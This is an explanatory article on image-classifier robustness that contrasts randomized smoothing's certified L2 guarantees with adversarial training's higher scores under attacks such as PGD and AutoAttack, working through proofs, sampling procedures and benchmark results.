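# Why randomized smoothing certifies L2 robustness while adversarial training scores higher under attack

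## Two defences and two kinds of score

Randomized smoothing and adversarial training are two ways of making an image classifier resist adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given picture, no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. Adversarially trained classifiers have no such proof, but they score higher when researchers attack them, and they hold the top places on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of robustness. Explanations of the difference depend largely on what each score measures, so both scores need careful definitions.

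### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an attacker could change a network's prediction almost at will by making an imperceptible change to a test image. The change has to be chosen deliberately. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described these inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) reproduce the standard illustration in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*: a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an attacker adds faint noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out that the two pictures may look identical to a human.

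Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its weights. This assumption favours the attacker, but a defence that works only while its details stay secret is weak, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

To turn any of this into a score, one has to decide what counts as a slight alteration. The convention is to choose a measure of size, called a norm, and a limit on it, called the perturbation budget. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two norms matter here:

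- L2 norm: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures.
- L-infinity norm: the largest single |δᵢ|.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK* that if a picture had only two pixel values, the changes within an L2 budget would fill a circle and those within an L-infinity budget would fill a square. An attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the change in a few places or spread it thinly. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each value separately, and the attacker can change every value by the maximum at once.

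Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 perturbation of 1.0 can change one pixel value by 255 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, ten values by about 80, a hundred by about 25, or a thousand by about 8.

Most of the relevant results concern two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, each 150,528 numbers at the common resolution of 224 by 224. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the leaderboard's budgets at 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 budget of 0.5 moves each value by a little more than 2 steps out of 255. Such limits are meant to be small enough that the correct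 label stays the same for every image within them. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting perturbations this small is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

### The two defences

Adversarial training changes how the network learns. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training pictures. In adversarial training, an attack first alters each training picture, within the budget, to raise the loss, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The attack is often projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The result is an ordinary network that processes each test picture once. Cohen and colleagues,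 who were promoting the rival method, called adversarial training the most successful empirical defence so far. They added that one typically cannot tell whether a given answer from such a network is robust, only that a specific attack failed to change it.

Randomized smoothing changes how a classifier answers. It runs any network, called the base classifier, on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation sigma added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier returns most often. The noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, so it can be thought of as drowning the perturbation out. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that the base classifier returns its most common class on a noisy copy of the input. Cohen and colleagues used p_A and sigma to derive a certified radius, an L2 distance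 within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. A higher p_A gives a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. The certificate therefore has a small chance of error, 0.1% per picture in Cohen and colleagues' main experiments, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call. On ImageNet, their best classifier for an L2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, meaning that it labelled 49% of test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

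### Why nobody knows the robust accuracy of a large network

Ideally, we would measure a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

The margin for a picture is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the strongest rival. The picture is robust if the smallest margin over all permitted perturbations is positive, but that minimum is hard to find. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If every unit stays in one of these two states, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but each unit that a perturbation could flip to the other state doubles the number of combinations to check.

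Complexity theory suggests that no fast method can exactly verify every ReLU network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. It also proves that, when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute changes, no fast algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a comparable hardness result for networks with only one hidden layer and a single output.

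These worst-case results don't determine how particular networks behave. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed exact robust accuracy for some small classifiers of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They rewrote the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state was not already determined. For one network and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, their program found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on all the others, in about ten hours on eight processors.

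They also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, running out of time on only 0.31% of pictures. But that network had been trained in a way that makes proofs easier, and its clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed pictures) was 27%. The networks that do best under attack are also hard to verify. Of two MNIST networks with the same architecture, the adversarially trained one took an average of 136 seconds per picture and the one trained for provability took 3.5 seconds, because the perturbation could flip 546 ReLUs in the first and 121 in the second.

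Progress since then has been limited. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's regular track included image classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with 100 test images for each network and 100 seconds per image. A network of 138 million parameters appeared only in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. Verification tools can save time by replacing the exact search with a cruder calculation that errs on the safe side. But they then lose completeness, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, which means they may fail to certify a picture that is robust.

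The exact robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier is also unknown. Even its answer on a single picture is an estimate from samples.

### Bounds from two sides

Researchers can place the unknown robust accuracy between two known numbers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains the reasoning. If an attack succeeds on some test inputs, those inputs are not robust, so the fraction that remains, called the accuracy under attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower this bound. The standard choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

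Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one required. Every such input is robust (with smoothing, up to the small chance of error), so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An input without a certificate may be fragile, or the proof method may be too weak to show that it is robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same networks, and notes that the second can never be lower than the first.

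Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of small networks, so we can check how far each bound is from the true value. The table converts their error rates into accuracies for one MNIST architecture, trained separately for each L-infinity budget. The certificates are the best that earlier methods had achieved for those networks.

| L-infinity budget | Accuracy under PGD attack | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
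|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

In every row, the certified score is further from the true robust accuracy than the score under attack. This fits the view of Croce and colleagues, who rank models by attacks alone because the upper bounds attacks give are typically much tighter than certified lower bounds. Still, at the largest budget the attack overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points, so a score under attack isn't always close to the true value. These gaps can't be assumed to hold on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because the networks were tiny, PGD alone is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and none of the certificates came from smoothing.

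### Splitting the gap

Each row of the table describes a single network. The comparison between the two defences is less tidy, since it usually sets the accuracy under attack of one classifier against the certified accuracy of another. Fix a test set, a norm and a budget, and let

- A be the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack,
- E be the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack,
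- C be the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

The visible gap between the defences is A − C, and it splits into two parts:

A − C = (A − E) + (E − C)

A − E compares the two defences under the same kind of test, and it can be positive or negative. E − C concerns only the smoothed classifier. Its robust accuracy lies somewhere between C and E, so E − C measures how uncertain that accuracy is and, apart from sampling error, cannot be negative. Suppose A is 80%, E is 72% and C is 60%. The visible gap, A − C, is then 20 points. Eight of those points are the difference between the two defences under attack, and the other twelve are the uncertainty about the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy.

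The split depends on the attack and the proof as well as on the classifiers. A better attack on smoothed classifiers would lower E, so A − E would grow and E − C would shrink by the same amount, leaving the visible gap unchanged. A better proof would raise C and narrow the visible gap. Both changes could happen with the same classifiers.

The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is at most A, and the smoothed classifier's is at least C. The true advantage of adversarial training is therefore at most A − C, and it could be much smaller or even negative.

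The gap has four possible explanations, which are compatible with one another. First, the two scores measure different things, since accuracy under attack counts the pictures on which known attacks failed, while certified accuracy counts only those with a proof. Second, the certificate may understate the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy, which may be well above C. Third, the noise may lower accuracy even without an attack, because it hides detail that the base classifier needs. Fourth, the base classifiers were trained on randomly perturbed pictures, while adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations chosen to do the most damage.

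## How Gaussian noise yields an L2 guarantee

The certified accuracy C depends on a theorem that converts the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of a picture into a distance. The copies form a cloud centred on the picture. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud shifts by the same amount, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The base classifier receives only samples from the cloud, so how often it returns each class can't change much. The guarantee comes from calculating the largest possible change.

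Three groups did this in 2018 and 2019 with different mathematics, and each obtained a larger radius than the last from the same vote.

### From privacy to information theory

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, began from a tool for protecting databases. A randomised computation is differentially private if altering one record barely changes the probability of any output, so that the output reveals little about any individual. They treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Write β and γ for two small numbers that set the strength of the protection. For any two pictures within an L2 distance L of each other, and any set S of outputs, the definition requires that

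P(output in S, first picture) ≤ e^β · P(output in S, second picture) + γ

It is a standard result that Gaussian noise with σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β makes the inequality hold for any β up to 1. The inequality still holds after any further processing of the noisy picture, so the network can have any architecture.

Applying the inequality to both classes shows that an attack within L leaves the top class with a probability of at least (p_A − γ)/e^β and raises a rival's probability from p_B to at most e^β·p_B + γ. The prediction therefore stays the same if p_A > e^(2β)·p_B + (1 + e^β)γ. Lecuyer and colleagues used this condition to produce the first certified results for a large ImageNet network, with a certified accuracy of 60% at an L2 radius of 0.1.

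Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions P and Q are. For an order α > 1, it is the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)^α under Q, divided by α − 1. Two Gaussian distributions whose centres are L apart have a divergence of αL²/(2σ²), and passing both through a classifier cannot increase it. Li and colleagues then proved that the top class can change only if the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities reaches a minimum that depends on p_A and p_B. The top class therefore stays the same while αL²/(2σ²) is below that minimum. Solving for L and choosing the α that makes it largest gives the radius.

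Cohen and colleagues later rewrote both results in one notation. Suppose the base classifier returns one class on 90% of noisy copies and a second class on the other 10%. The privacy argument certifies a radius of about 0.39σ, the divergence argument about 1.03σ, and Cohen and colleagues' own theorem 1.28σ. The two earlier arguments give smaller radii because they summarise the overlap of the two clouds in one or two numbers before accounting for what a classifier could do with it, while Cohen and colleagues worked with the clouds directly.

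### The theorem and the worst base classifier

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. Suppose that on noisy copies of a picture x, the base classifier returns class A with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A under every perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

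R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to large networks even though nobody knows what regularities they satisfy.

The two-class proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the vote.

1. Fix a perturbation δ with L2 norm ‖δ‖. The smoothed classifier still answers A at x + δ if the base classifier returns A with a probability above one half on the new cloud, centred at x + δ. All we know is that it returns A with probability at least p_A on the old cloud, centred at x.
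2. Every noisy picture z has a probability density in each cloud. The ratio of the new density to the old is exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)). The term δᵀ(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio therefore rises as z moves in that direction, and moving sideways makes no difference to it.
3. In the worst case, the pictures labelled A have a total probability of p_A in the old cloud and as little as possible in the new one. The set that achieves this contains the pictures with the lowest ratios, up to some cut-off. Any other set includes pictures above the cut-off and omits pictures below it, and swapping them, at equal old-cloud probability, would lower the new-cloud total. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 as a rule for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. Since the ratio depends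 only on the distance along δ, the set is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
4. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability p_A in the old cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. The centre of the new cloud is closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

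With more than two classes, the same argument applies separately to A and the rival. The probability of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the rival's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

The half-space is itself a possible base classifier, so the proof also shows that no radius larger than R can be certified from the class probabilities alone. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B gives a smoothed classifier whose answer changes. Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight in this sense.

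The certified radius R is tight for the worst classifier that could have produced the vote, which may be very different from the network in use. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing leaves it unchanged and R equals the true distance to the boundary. But Cohen and colleagues also constructed an opposite case, in which R is far smaller than the true robust radius. The input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. Wherever the input lies, the noisy copies land in the B band at most 45% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns A under any perturbation. Yet at input 0, p_A is about 0.55 and the certified radius is only 0.12. Widening the band until p_A approaches one half shrinks the certified radius toward zero. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires some information beyond the vote.

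### A second proof

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. It tracks how the smoothed score of one class, A, changes as the image changes. Let p(x) be this score, defined as the probability that the base classifier returns A on noisy copies of x. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input a distance d changes the output by at most K·d.

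Averaging over Gaussian noise makes p Lipschitz with constant K = √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, however jagged the base classifier is. This gives only a weak guarantee, because the certified radius never exceeds about 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous. Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is also 1/σ-Lipschitz, which gives a stronger guarantee.

To see why, take σ = 1 and a unit vector u. Let f be 1 where the base classifier returns A and 0 elsewhere, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) along u is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of p along u is the average of f(x + ε)(ε·u) over the noise ε. Among all functions f with average p, this average is largest when f is 1 exactly where ε·u exceeds −Φ⁻¹(p). This region is again a half-space, and the average for it is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore at most 1, and rescaling to a general noise level σ gives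 a bound of 1/σ.

The transformed score of the top class falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and the runner-up's rises by at most 1/σ, so the top class stays ahead within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For example, with two classes, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.977, the top class keeps at least 84.1% of the vote at a distance of 0.25 and cannot fall to 50% before a distance of about 0.5.

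The proof also shows that each percentage point of p_A adds more radius as p_A nears 100%. Raising p_A from 97.7% to 99.87% adds as much radius as raising it from 50% to 84.1%.

### Why the guarantee covers an L2 ball

Neither proof depends on the direction of the perturbation. The noise on each pixel value is independent and has the same standard deviation σ, so the density of a noise pattern ε is proportional to the product of d factors of the form exp(−εᵢ²/(2σ²)). Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the density depends only on ε₁² + … + ε_d², the squared L2 norm of ε. The noise is therefore distributed equally in all directions, and the overlap of two noise distributions depends only on the L2 distance between their centres.

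Every perturbation with L2 norm less than R is safe, while any longer perturbation would change the smoothed prediction for some base classifier with the same vote. So without further information about the base classifier, Gaussian smoothing guarantees robustness to exactly the perturbations in an L2 ball of radius R.

Other noise distributions give certified regions of different shapes. The density of Laplace noise falls with the sum of the absolute changes to each coordinate, which is the L1 norm. With Laplace noise of scale λ, Li and colleagues obtained an L1 radius of −λ·log(1 − p_A + p_B). Getting an L-infinity guarantee from Gaussian noise requires fitting the box of permitted perturbations inside the L2 ball.

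Cohen and colleagues argued that larger pictures tolerate more noise, so their certified radius can be larger even though the formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on small pictures with noise of standard deviation σ. It can be adapted to pictures twice as wide and twice as tall by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels and passing the result to the same base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the large picture can carry noise of 2σ, and the certified radius doubles. Copying a given visible change onto four times as many pixels also doubles its L2 norm, so by this argument the guarantee covers the same visible changes at both sizes.

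### How large p_A has to be

The table gives the p_A needed to certify a given radius, using R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | 0.99997 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2.0 | practically 1 | 0.99997 | 0.977 |
| 3.0 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.999 |

Doubling the noise lowers the vote share p_A needed to certify a radius of 0.5 from 97.7% to 84.1%. But the base classifier then has to recognise much noisier pictures, so p_A usually falls, and the best noise level depends on the radius.

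An ordinary network rarely reaches these values because it wasn't trained on such noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy was close to zero when they left the noise out of training, so they added it to the training images, as did Cohen and colleagues.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues supplied two sampling procedures, one for answering and one for certifying.

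PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for each class. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two largest counts. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, it returns the leading class on a 70 to 30 split but abstains on a 60 to 40 split. The chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is at most α.

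More samples mean fewer abstentions. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway, so moving to 10,000 samples raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%.

CERTIFY has to name the top class and put a lower limit on its probability.

1. Draw a small first batch of noisy copies (100 in the main experiments) and take the most common answer as a guess at the top class.
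2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch (100,000) and count how often the base classifier returns that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count, since the guess was chosen for doing well there.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from the count. This is a standard confidence limit derived from the exact binomial distribution, and with α = 0.001 it lies at or below the true p_A with a probability of at least 99.9%.
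4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The 0.1% failure probability comes from the third step. If the lower bound is valid, the theorem applies and the radius is correct. A wrong guess in the first step is mostly harmless, because a class other than the top one will rarely have a lower bound above one half.

CERTIFY simplifies the calculation by setting p_B to 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, as if all the other votes went to a single class. Cohen and colleagues observed that this is usually close to the truth. But it makes CERTIFY abstain whenever the top class has less than half of the vote, even if the second-place class is far behind. These abstentions are common at high noise levels. Salman and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues that did best at radius 0.5 abstained on 15.2% of images,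 and the one that did best at radius 1.5 abstained on 29.5%.

The failure probability applies to each picture separately, so a few certificates in a large test set could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that gives a lower bound on certified accuracy over the whole test set. For their 500 ImageNet pictures, requiring 99.9% confidence in that bound lowers the certified accuracy by about one percentage point, which they call negligible.

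The theorem describes the ideal smoothed classifier, but PREDICT has to answer from a finite sample. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close to an even split. PREDICT would then often abstain, even though the ideal classifier would still give the right answer.

### What sampling limits and what it costs

Suppose the base classifier returns A on all n samples. The lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), and no vote can do better, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this works out as follows:

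- 100 samples: 1.5σ
- 1,000 samples: about 2.5σ
- 10,000 samples: 3.2σ
- 100,000 samples: about 3.8σ
- 1,000,000 samples: about 4.3σ

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the limit on the certified radius by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimated that reaching 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. The failure probability α matters much less. Cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million, with 100,000 samples, lowers the limit only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

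At the L2 budget of 0.5 used on RobustBench, estimating p_A from samples only slightly raises the share of votes needed for certification. With σ = 0.25, the base classifier must return the top class on about 97.9% of 100,000 samples, compared with 97.7% if p_A were known exactly. With σ = 0.5, it needs about 84.5% instead of 84.1%. So finite sampling can't account for much of the visible gap at this budget, although it becomes decisive at large radii.

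Time is a larger problem. Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At those speeds, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take nearly 42 hours, and the 50,000 pictures usually used to test ImageNet classifiers would take about 64 days, which is why they certified only 500 of them. Classifying an ImageNet picture without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples.

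### Certified accuracies in 2019

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues trained one 110-layer base classifier for each noise level. The table shows the certified accuracy at five radii and the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

| σ | Largest possible radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
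| 0.50 | 1.9 | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Certified accuracy is zero only at radii too large to certify with the number of samples used. With σ = 0.25, it drops from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0 because of this limit, so the zero doesn't show how the classifier behaves at that distance.

At radius 0.5, the best certified accuracy was 43%, and noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 did almost equally well. The classifier with noise level 0.5 needed a much smaller share of the vote to certify each image, but it had to classify noisier images, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

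On ImageNet, the 49% at radius 0.5 came from a 50-layer network with σ = 0.25. The best certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. These scores depend partly on the theorem, since the earlier bounds of Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues certified fewer pictures for the same ImageNet classifier. Salman and colleagues raised these 2019 figures within months by training the base classifiers differently, without changing the theorem or CERTIFY.

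## How adversarial training reaches its benchmark scores

The visible gap, A − C, depends as much on A, the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack, as on the certified accuracy, C. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, A rose from 69% for the best leaderboard entry from 2019 to 85% for the best from 2023. Both entries use the same core method, and most of the improvement came from larger networks and far more training images.

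### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label of picture x, and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

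where E is the average over pictures. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem: find weights that keep even this worst loss small.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). They worked with the L-infinity norm, but the L2 version differs only in how it takes a step and how it returns to the budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5, training on one picture goes like this:

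1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ with an L2 norm of at most 0.5.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values at x + δ. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Take a step of fixed length α in that direction, replacing δ with δ + α·g/‖g‖. With α = 0.1, ten steps are enough to cross the whole ball.
4. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds 0.5, multiply δ by 0.5/‖δ‖, which gives the nearest point in the ball. Clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
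5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically ten times in all.
6. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on x + δ.

The L-infinity version uses only the sign of each entry of g, so every pixel value moves by the full step. It then reduces any change larger than the budget to the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single such step. One step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget, so later work takes several steps.

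Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Many of the best models use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss adds a second term to the ordinary loss on the unperturbed picture. This term is a weight β times the largest difference that PGD can find between the network's class probabilities on the unperturbed picture and on a perturbed copy. A larger β usually lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues tried values from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Clean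 accuracy fell steadily from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under attack peaked at β = 3 and was lower at 6 than at 2.

### Why the training yields no certificate

Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the objective itself contains a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on that image. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a maximum below ln 2, about 0.69, means the correct class has more than half of the probability under every permitted perturbation.

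But PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. A ten-step attack evaluates about ten points in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, and the loss could be much higher elsewhere in it. Low loss on the training images also doesn't guarantee low loss around a new image.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing points of higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The runs ended at many peaks, far apart from one another, but the losses at those peaks were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The peaks were also much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

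"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported 46% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network against the strongest attacks in the paper, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. RobustBench now lists the network at 44.04%. Several years of better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by about two points, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the original score was nearly right.

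A proof of robustness would have to come from a verification tool, and these networks are far too large to verify exactly. The network at the top of the L2 leaderboard has 267 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest image classifier in the regular track of the 2025 verification competition.

A network can be trained so that a proof of its robustness succeeds, but this greatly reduces its accuracy. One RobustBench entry, a five-layer network trained for verifiability, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at the L-infinity budget of 8/255 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack. These figures are lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy, which is therefore known to within half a point. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and it ranks 92nd.

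### Training on the benchmark's perturbations

Adversarial training suits these benchmarks unusually well. The trainer chooses the set S, and Croce and colleagues designed their leaderboards so that the test budgets match the ones used in training. A network tested on L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 is trained entirely on perturbations within the same limit, found by an attack much like the ones in the test.

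This is legitimate, since the benchmark is supposed to measure accuracy within the budget. But the benefit can be narrow. Croce and colleagues tested three networks trained against L-infinity attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog added. The networks labelled between 22% and 39% correctly, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Fog seems to be an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

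AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence. Each one tries only the pictures that have survived so far.

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy as the loss.
- The second is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the network's scores for the correct class and its strongest rival, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network's scores are very large. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores alone can't stall this search.
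- The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that turns the picture into a chosen wrong class. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

The attacks need no tuning, so a tester can't weaken them by choosing a poor step size, and the last attack covers cases where gradients are misleading. The leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers, including smoothed ones, to keep the evaluation standardised.

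In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an adversarially trained network labelled 46 of 50 pictures correctly. It still labelled 29 correctly after a plain PGD attack, 27 after AutoAttack's first component, and 26 after its second. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that a 40-step PGD attack gives scores only about one point higher than AutoAttack. So for ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice of attack matters much less than the improvements in training described below.

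### What raised the scores

CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity budget of 8/255 has the longest record of scores. Unless another source is named, the scores here come from RobustBench, which lists the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known evaluation has produced for each network. Most of the networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks named by depth and width. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design.

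TRADES scored 53.08% under attack, nine points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, with the same architecture and no extra data. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

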